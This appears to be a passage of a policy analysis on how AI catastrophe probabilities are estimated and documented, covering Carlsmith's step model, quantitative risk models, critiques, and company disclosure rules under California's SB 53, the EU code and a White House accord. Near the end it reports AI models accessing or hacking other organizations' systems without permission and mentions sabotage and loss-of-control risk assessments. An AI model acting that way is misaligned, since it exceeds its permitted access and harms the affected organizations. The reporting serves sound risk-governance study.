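|---|---|---|---|
| The systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% | 6% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 35% | 95% | 12% |
| Dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% | 22% |

Carlsmith's total in this version is 4.6%. The two men hardly disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. Most of the gap between their totals comes from their different views on how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether anyone would stop the dangerous ones. A reader who saw only the totals might easily have guessed that they disagreed about the pace of progress.

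Carlsmith's steps have also been useful to people who haven't made their own estimates. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organizes its evidence under claims that closely follow his, so readers can look up the evidence for a particular step.

The published reviews may not be a fair sample. According to *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, an academic economist also reviewed the report but declined to make the review public in that format. One missing review out of more than a dozen creates only a small selection effect.

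In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his total to more than 10%. The probabilities printed below the note still multiply to 5%, his earlier total, so they don't show how he reached the new one. He could have got to 10% by raising the probability of one step, such as the third from 40% to 78%, or by raising each of the first five a little, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%. A critic would need to know which he did, because one large change suggests a specific new argument or piece of evidence, while five small ones could reflect a general change of mood.

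### Whether multiplying steps lowers the answer

Some critics think the method itself pushes estimates down. People hesitate to give very high probabilities, so each extra step tends to shrink the total. They may also fail to imagine how different the world would look if the earlier steps had already happened. If AI systems had just done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, that would be evidence that the precautions were inadequate, and the next step should probably get a higher probability than it would today. A catastrophe could also happen without all the steps happening.

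Suppose a forecaster doesn't like to give probabilities above 80%. If she breaks the path to catastrophe into five steps and gives each 80%, the probability of catastrophe is 0.8⁵, or 33%. If she lists five things that must all go right for humanity to survive and, with the same caution, gives each 80%, survival gets 33% and catastrophe gets 67%. Soares preferred the second framing because he thought many things had to go right.

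Carlsmith replies that a short argument can hide necessary steps, so using fewer steps isn't automatically fairer. He tried the three-step version and versions framed around the chance of being fine, and got about the same answer from each. But he had deliberately made the numbers consistent, and he admits that the exercise does little to rule out bias. A better test would be to assign the versions to different people at random.

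The layout of the inquiry's form could therefore change the estimates people write on it, as the templates did in the fraud experiment. The form could ask for the overall estimate first and the steps afterwards. If the researcher's first answer was 30% but her steps multiplied to 10%, she would have to work out which she believed.

### From vibes to 2.76%

In June 2025 a writer on an online forum published a long account of his p(doom), his estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. He said he had previously reached it "mostly through vibes". This time he used a debate host's list of 11 claims that would each be a reason not to expect doom, such as "AGI [artificial general intelligence] isn't coming soon". He assigned probabilities to most of the claims and combined them in a flowchart, which produced 30.63%. He then adjusted for broader considerations and ended with 2.76% by 2040.

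Using the template didn't make him an expert on the claims. He skipped one as a repeat and admitted that several were beyond him. He said his 80% for a good future, if people learn to control superintelligent AI, was based on "nothing but vibes". The two decimal places are clearly false precision. But some of the record is informative. A year earlier, he had put the chance that AI would share human interests by default at about 60%, and two papers showing AI models misbehaving had brought him down to 40%. A reader who thinks he misread those papers can therefore challenge that specific change.

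The final adjustments mattered far more than the 11 claims. He multiplied his 30.63% by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters weren't worried, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials didn't seem to be either. He called these Bayes factors, but a Bayes factor should multiply the odds, not the probability. A probability of 30.63% means odds of 0.44 to 1, and multiplying those odds by all three factors gives 0.040 to 1, or a probability of 3.8%.

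His readers found larger problems. The 0.2 relied on a study in which superforecasters gave an average of 0.12%, but a commenter pointed out that the organizers had chosen those forecasters because they were skeptical about AI risk. Another reader, who worked in government, thought he had greatly overestimated what senior officials know, and would have ignored those officials entirely.

| Correction | Estimate |
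|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| Apply the factors to the odds | 3.8% |
| Also remove the superforecaster factor | 17% |
| Also remove the factor for developers and officials | 25% |

Removing the superforecaster factor altogether probably goes too far, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also gave low figures. But the record let strangers work out within one page that his answer could be nine times higher if they rejected some of his assumptions, which they couldn't have done with a figure based only on intuition.

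The writer had also expected an estimate between 1% and 5%, as he warned readers, and his result fell in that range. One commenter suspected that he might have picked different factors if the flowchart had given a different result. He could have avoided this suspicion by choosing the factors before calculating the first number, much as researchers register a trial before they see the data.

Commenters also disagreed about what "doom" means. A participant in the skeptics' study put his p(doom) at 20% to 30% but the chance of extinction below 5%, because his definition of doom included futures in which people survive but lose control. Another commenter had assumed that everyone meant extinction.

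### Models with recorded expert inputs

Most of the figures so far come from one person's judgment. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, have tried to build something closer to the risk models used for nuclear plants. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, which they have tested in depth only on cyberattacks. For each type of attack, they estimate how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a successful one does.

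Suppose 100 groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is 100 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $100 million a year. If AI lets each group attempt 30 attacks and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $240 million. The figures without AI can often come from past attacks. Experts estimate the figures with AI by considering a task an AI model might be able to do and judging how much a model that could do it would help an attacker. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, their confidence in that range and a written reason.

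Murray and colleagues also checked whether a reviewer would notice false entries. They gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging after the Nimrod case, in which QinetiQ signed off on reports without reading them, and the inquiry could repeat the test with little effort. But the test involved one reviewer in a field with plenty of past cases, and he might have missed a subtler falsehood.

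The records took a lot of work to produce, and one model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts for a study of ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Nine took part, and we don't know what the others would have said. Each participant had to supply about 50 estimates with reasons.

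Some of the entries looked odd in ways that an average would have concealed. One expert estimated that a risk factor would be a third as high with AI as without it, apparently having overlooked the starting figure. Another gave the same answer no matter how capable the AI was.

For the other eight types of attack, the team used an AI model playing five different cybersecurity experts. In the ransomware study, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. It also wrote a reason for every number. A long rationale from a human at least shows that she spent time on it, but an AI model can write one for almost any figure in seconds.

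Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They published the numbers so that experts could see where they disagree, which was also Carlsmith's main hope.

None of this work yields a p(doom). *Scalable Delphi* (2026) calls quantitative AI risk modeling "emerging" and AI-assisted cyberattacks one of its most developed areas. Murray, Barrett and colleagues think their method could also cover loss of control over AI, but they haven't tested it there. They acknowledge that they favored scenarios with historical precedents and that the method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses. An AI catastrophe would be both unprecedented and extreme, so the best records currently cover the risks least like it.

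They also point out a drawback of splitting a judgment into smaller parts. An expert who estimates whether a government's hackers will get into a network can draw on everything she knows about such attempts. If she has to work from a list of routes and estimate each one separately, she will miss any that aren't listed. The AI researcher could face the same problem if the inquiry asked her to split her 50% estimate that nobody stops a dangerous system into separate estimates for ten ways of stopping it.

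### Should governments ignore these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts, not to people publishing them. A government that restricts the release of AI models, for example, disadvantages companies and people who would have benefited. It owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, which a forecaster's hunch can't provide.

"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to AI catastrophe has happened. Another is to use a reliable theory. We can estimate the risk from large asteroids because we have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects them, but we have no such theory of technology and politics. The third is personal judgment,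 which we might trust if the forecaster had a good track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't help in judging a forecaster's estimates of AI catastrophe. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million questions to show that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

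These numbers are so large because the two forecasters give different answers to only one question in a hundred. If every question were about an event with a one-in-1,000 chance, the first forecaster would be ahead under the first rule about 98% of the time after 600 independent questions. So people could test whether someone exaggerates small risks. But they would still have to assume that skill at predicting events such as dam failures carries over to AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to doubt that.

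Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to clearly explain the process and evidence behind them, and they want policymakers to ignore surveys that simply aggregate researchers' numbers. But they place the burden of proof mainly on high estimates, because people use those to argue for restrictions. They favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible. One reader replied that the uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Their essay also predicts that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is another forecast without a track record. Carlsmith adds that our actions often amount to bets about the future even when nobody states a probability, so a government that does nothing is also relying on a judgment about the risk.

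*Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why low estimates also need support. A risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster if its main argument is correct. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, but there is a 10% chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a million. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure. Someone who puts AI catastrophe at one in a million therefore has to show both that her argument leads to that number and that the argument is very unlikely to be flawed. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the general point but conclude that every forecast that allows for its model being mistaken includes a guess, because no model can estimate the chance that it is itself mistaken.

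Another reader of their essay raised a problem that a good record could at least expose. Forecasters can estimate the risk from an asteroid without considering human action, then estimate how much a defense would help. But with AI, people create the danger, and companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 10% could be assuming that governments will do nothing new or that they will respond vigorously, and a minister deciding whether to act needs to know which.

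### Other ways to state or use a judgment

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) uses the example of a six-sided die of which we have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star, so the evidence supports rolling a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four sides could have a star, so the Plausibility of rolling one is 4/6. If we guess from the sides we have seen, the probability is 1/3.

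For AI, an expert would divide 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. If the researcher said 4%, 36% and 60%, her Belief would be 4% and her Plausibility 64%. Lohn's formula for probability leaves out the ignorance and gives 4 / (4 + 36), which is her original 10%. A colleague who said 10%, 90% and 0% would have the same probability but would be claiming to know far more.

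Lohn applies this to a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk at 25%, 250 times the skeptical group's 0.1%. In principle, both groups could see equally strong evidence for catastrophe (0.05%) and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

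The questions take little effort and seem worth asking. The resulting numbers may be no more reliable than a p(doom), and Lohn concedes that they too try to "quantify the unknowable". They can also be very sensitive to small changes in an expert's answers. An expert who sees 0.1% evidence for catastrophe and 0.3% against has a probability of 25%, but if she raises the first figure to 0.2%, the probability becomes 40%. And almost anything we know little about will have a high Plausibility, which could alarm people for no good reason.

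Other institutions rely on subjective judgments. Investors' guesses about whether a company will go bankrupt affect its share price, which people treat as a hard fact, even though nobody can watch the company go through the same month a thousand times to see how often it goes bankrupt. A doctor's prognosis also requires judgment, because no patient is exactly average. If society accepts these guesses, it seems odd to dismiss a researcher's 10% estimate just because it is subjective.

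Investors lose money when they're wrong, while people who state a p(doom) usually don't. Betting on catastrophe is awkward because nobody could collect if it happened. Instead, a skeptic can pay a worried person $100 now in return for a larger sum in 2050 if the world survives. At 4% interest, someone who saw no risk would agree to repay up to $256. Someone who put the risk at 2% would agree to $262, and someone who put it at 10% would agree to $285. But an interest rate of 4.4% would raise the maximum repayment nearly as much as the 10% risk does, so we could learn little about catastrophe from a market in such bets.

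Defenders of bare numbers can argue, more modestly, that even an unexplained estimate tells us more than a vague phrase. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high", which could mean 2% or 40%. Carlsmith gives figures because he thinks they communicate better than a phrase like "significant risk". A bare number also takes seconds to give, so busy people and people who can't fully explain their reasons can take part. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that officials can't do much with a bare number because they turn it back into a vague feeling, as Khan's 15% suggests. They also think surveys attract people who already worry about AI. Both sides could accept bare numbers as evidence of what experts believe without treating them as measurements of the risk.

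### High and low estimates under a strict rule

If the inquiry required only a written account of the reasoning, it could accept Carlsmith's 5%, the forum writer's 2.76% (after corrections) and probably Soares's 77%. It could also accept many of the tournament forecasts, including some well below 1%. It would have to reject Khan's 15% as she stated it, and Carlsmith's "more than 10%" until he said which steps had changed. In this small and unrepresentative group, the documented estimates include both high and low figures.

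Requiring data or a tested model behind every number would rule out all the published estimates of AI catastrophe. Murray and colleagues' baseline figures for cyberattacks might come closest to meeting that requirement, but they aren't estimates of catastrophe.

Between these extremes, the result depends on what counts as evidence. In the study Lohn discusses, the concerned group put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments and on the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones extinct. The skeptics distrusted long arguments and thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly. A rule that fully credited careful chains of reasoning would make it easier for the concerned group to publish, while one that required historical frequencies would favor the skeptics. Narayanan and Kapoor's version, under which mainly high estimates need justification, would also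 tend to lower the published average.

No study seems to have collected published p(doom) figures, graded the records behind them and checked whether the high or the low figures have better support. The 2022 tournament would be a good place to start, because its organizers asked people with high and low estimates for their reasons.

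## What AI companies must document about catastrophic risk

Large AI developers have less choice than the researcher about whether to document their judgments. California and the European Union both have rules on documenting catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, and six companies made further promises to the White House in September 2026. Only the EU's rules call for an estimate of how probable a catastrophe is, and companies send their estimates to a regulator.

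### What the rules ask for

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping someone's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. Because this definition covers both extinction and an attack that kills 60 people, we can't infer a company's p(doom) from its statement about "catastrophic risk".

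A large developer must publish a framework, a mostly procedural document that describes how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, what it does about them and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments and their results. The law doesn't specify what form the results should take or require a probability.

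Suppose the AI researcher worked for such a company and told her managers that its next model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping control and killing more than 50 people. The company could report that it had assessed the risk and found the model below its threshold for concern. The law doesn't expressly require it to publish her figure or her reasons. A summary that hid a serious warning might violate the law's ban on misleading statements, but readers wouldn't know about the warning.

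The ban on misleading statements exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. This gives companies a reason to keep good records, which can show that an estimate was reasonable when they made it. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

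The public learns less about models that companies use internally. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and from 2027 the office will publish anonymized totals each year.

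The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to what the inquiry wants. The code is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. According to CSET, the Georgetown University center where Lohn works, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of every "systemic" (very large-scale) risk they identify, then compare these estimates with measurable risk tiers they defined in advance. Defining the tiers first is a little like declaring a trial's main outcome before the trial starts.

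The code allows verbal grades instead of numerical probabilities, so a company could call a risk "unlikely" and its impact "high". But the company also has to justify why the remaining risk is acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail, which is much more like an evidence record than anything in SB 53. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. For estimating the probability of losing control of an AI system, the state of the art still depends heavily on people like our researcher.

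Companies give this analysis to the EU's AI Office in a Model Report before they put a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, contrasts this with California, where companies post their reports on their own websites. Confidentiality may make companies more candid with the EU, but it also usually prevents outside experts from checking the estimates.

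The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) deals more with controls than with judgments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board hears from all of them. None of the layers, as the magazine describes them, involves publishing anything or estimating a probability. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

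In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

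| Rule | Does it ask for a probability? | What evidence must the company provide? | Who reads it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, new models | No | Summaries of risk assessments and their results | The public, with redactions |
| SB 53, internal use | No | A summary of any assessment | A state office |
| EU code | Yes, in numbers or words | The analysis behind the estimate and a justification for accepting the risk | The EU's AI Office |
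| White House Accord | No | Not specified, though an auditor checks the controls | A committee of the company's board |

There are large gaps between these rules. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a US company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behavior it discovers in testing. Existing laws mostly apply after a data breach, harm to consumers or an effect on investors. The administration is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other problems, according to The Next Web's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). That system would cover events that have already happened, not estimates of future ones such as the researcher's 10%.

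### Expert judgment in company reports

Companies' reports on new models contain many test results, but some of the most important conclusions rest on opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Opus 4.6. The company's safety policy imposed further requirements on any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the automated tests that the results could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its staff. None of the 16 participants thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

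An outsider can trace this conclusion to the survey, but no further. If the 16 had been a random sample of the staff, and about 17% of all staff disagreed, there would still have been a 5% chance that the sample included none of them. Employees also have an interest in releasing the model. Even a unanimous survey of the whole company would show only what its staff believed, and their opinions had replaced the tests that might have checked those beliefs.

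Anthropic had given more of its reasoning in a pilot report on sabotage, published in October 2025. The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Anthropic's models acting against people's intentions in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but doubted some of the argument and evidence. A record should make such criticism possible, though METR's would have been easier to develop if the conclusion had included a number.

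According to its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI didn't have definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it turned on the safeguards for that level of danger. A rule that gave no weight to poorly documented warnings would have discouraged that precaution.

Companies also describe catastrophic risks to investors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The warning is frank, but it's compatible with almost any probability. It may also be partly defensive, since investors would find it harder to complain later that they weren't told.

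### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The companies did especially badly on analyzing and evaluating risks. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 28% for risk analysis. None of the 12 published probability or severity scores for the risks it had identified.

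These low scores don't necessarily mean that the companies manage risk badly. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained a commitment but did not assess the commitment's quality. A company could earn credit for defining a danger threshold that was far too high to catch anything. Another might do careful work in private but score badly because it wrote little down. The researchers acknowledge both problems and describe their criteria as an aspirational benchmark for a young industry.

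It's also unclear how closely other people's scores would match these. One researcher scored three of the four areas, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed the results until few disagreements remained. That probably removed some mistakes, but it didn't measure how often two people working separately would give the same score. The SWARM Project tested this for intelligence reports and found that single raters were unreliable. A similar test would be fairly easy here, because Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores.

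The ranking depends on how much each area counts.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% |
| Overall, with equal weights | 34% | 33% |

OpenAI is ahead in the two areas closest to judging how large a risk is. Without governance, it leads by 33% to 29%. Governance counts for a quarter of the total, and OpenAI would come first if that weight were less than about 19%. Other groups' rankings differ too. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it looked at more than the frameworks. The paper discloses a possible conflict of interest, since SaferAI, where the researchers work, had helped write the framework that came third.

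As with tradecraft scores, evidence about outcomes is missing. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, but they assume that a framework's quality goes along with lower risk. Nobody seems to have checked whether companies with higher scores assess their models more accurately or have fewer accidents, and a difference would be hard to detect with 12 companies.

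### Letting auditors see the evidence

An auditor with access to a company could check its documents for errors and omissions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors interview staff and examine internal records and the models themselves. They argue that readers of public reports can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld bad news, and that some details should stay secret anyway. The board, and sometimes regulators, would get the auditors' full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

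The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which is roughly the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more access and rely less on the company's word. At the highest, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. Nobody yet knows how to achieve either of the top two levels. Labeling the inquiry's records in a similar way would also help readers, by showing how thoroughly anyone had investigated.

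Several features of the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would have helped with the Nimrod safety case. Auditors would choose their own criteria instead of accepting the company's. Their findings would expire when the underlying assumptions stopped being true, which might happen within days of a change to a model. Another body would audit the auditors. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise", which is close to what Power feared in the 1990s. Part of their solution is more auditing, a response Power would probably have recognized. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organizations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the proposal as well as relevant experience.

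Even a perfect audit wouldn't settle the researcher's question, because an auditor couldn't confirm that the 16 employees were right. She could confirm that they answered a survey and that nobody pressured them. She could also read their reasons and find out whether anyone had raised doubts elsewhere.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, one draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the new industry time to grow. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use third parties. The companies' December promise to the White House could produce audits years before 2030, but breaking it would not be illegal.

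*Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published a year after SB 53 passed, explains why California started with disclosure. Governments may get stuck with bad rules if they act before they understand AI, but people may get hurt while governments wait for good evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by making companies disclose what they know and letting officials check it. The report offers guidance on carrying out the law and treats basic questions as open, including how detailed companies' frameworks should be, so it is early to judge SB 53 a success or a failure.

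### Looking for the four costs

The frameworks are vague in places. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to important decisions, including whether to pause development. Many thresholds depended on words like "severe" with no way to measure them. Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. But SB 53 can't have caused most of this, because companies had generally published these frameworks before it passed. They had promised to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

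The law gives companies a reason to keep their future frameworks vague. They can be fined up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so a precise promise is riskier than a loose one. The fine is small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need a framework, though lawsuits and bad publicity might cost more.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and kept its older safety policy alongside it. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Having two documents could be an example of Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, with one for the authorities and another that describes the work. It could also help preserve candor, if the company feels free to write more in a policy that the law doesn't require. We would need to see how both kinds of document change over the next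 few years, at more than one company, to know which is happening.

There is less evidence about box-ticking. Nobody seems to have measured how much text companies copy from each other or from their own earlier reports, although the methods researchers used on doctors' notes would work here. SB 53 lets a company put the required information in a system card it would have published anyway. That keeps the burden low, but it also lets a company comply without any new thinking. Scores may also encourage copying. The typical company could nearly triple its score by adopting its competitors' best provisions, and the scorers couldn't tell whether it intended to follow them.

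False precision doesn't seem to be a problem in these documents so far. If anything, they give readers too few numbers. The EU's measurable tiers might produce some spurious numbers, but only AI Office staff could see them.

The cost with the best evidence is the exclusion of judgments that are hard to support. Cohere's framework rejects several risks, including AI systems that copy themselves, on the grounds that the methods for studying their likelihood are immature. Immature methods are a reason for uncertainty, but Cohere treated them as a reason to leave the risks out, much as the IPCC left the faster ice flow out of its sea-level range. Meta and OpenAI both include "measurable" among their criteria for which risks to cover. All 12 companies scored 10% or less on having a process for discovering new kinds of risk, for which there would be nothing to cite at first. No law forced these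 choices, which shows that companies can exclude poorly documented risks on their own, and a strict evidence rule would make those exclusions easier to justify.

It's hard to say whether companies now publish fewer judgments about risk, because nobody seems to have counted them before and after SB 53. Six of the 18 companies that voluntarily promised in Seoul to publish a framework hadn't done so when Stelling and colleagues did their study, and those six may well differ from the rest.

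Outsiders have noticed some problems by reading published documents. xAI's draft framework set specific limits on what its models should be able to do. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those limits on cybersecurity tests, and outsiders could notice this because the draft was public. They could also see that xAI had released the model without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. The final version of the framework came out in August without the limits. The timing may be a coincidence, but publishing the draft didn't make xAI stick to it. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework, such as removing limits like these, must now publish a justification within 30 days.

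Reports of actual incidents may have had more influence. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's language about models that hack into other systems to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which its models accessed other organizations' systems without permission. Warnings about things that haven't happened are easier to ignore. Axios describes a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Better documentation might have made those warnings more persuasive, or might only have made it easier to show afterwards who had ignored them.

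### Why researchers are a different case

All these duties apply only to companies. An independent researcher can publish a p(doom) estimate without filing anything, and there are good reasons for this difference.

A company controls much of the evidence about its own models, including test results that nobody else can reproduce and incidents that nobody else saw. If it doesn't document them, the public may never learn about them. The researcher works mostly from published sources and her own experience, so a record from her would make her reasoning easier to follow but reveal few new facts about AI. A company with over $500 million in revenue can also hire people to write its reports, while she would have to write hers in her own time.

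Companies and independent researchers can respond differently to a burdensome rule. A company that wants to release an advanced model in California has to produce a report, though it may produce a vague one. An independent researcher can stop giving estimates. So the main danger with companies is that their statements get worse, while the main danger with independent researchers is a selection effect, because we see estimates only from those still willing to give them.

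A mandate for researchers would also be harder to enforce. An investigator can prove that a company falsely claimed a model passed a test, but nobody can prove that an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050 was false. Punishing people for publishing undocumented forecasts would also probably violate free-speech protections in the United States. The mandate would therefore have to work by having inquiries or agencies refuse to use undocumented estimates, which would still circulate in interviews and on social media.

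Company reports can't replace independent estimates, because each report covers only one company's models, usually over a fairly short period. Suppose six companies each release four models a year from 2027 to 2050, and each release has an independent 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe. Every company could honestly describe its latest model's risk as very low. But across all 576 releases, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9998⁵⁷⁶, or about 11%, slightly higher than the researcher's estimate. No company has to calculate this combined risk, so if an evidence rule silenced the independent researchers who do, officials could have reassuring reports from every company and no estimate of the total risk.
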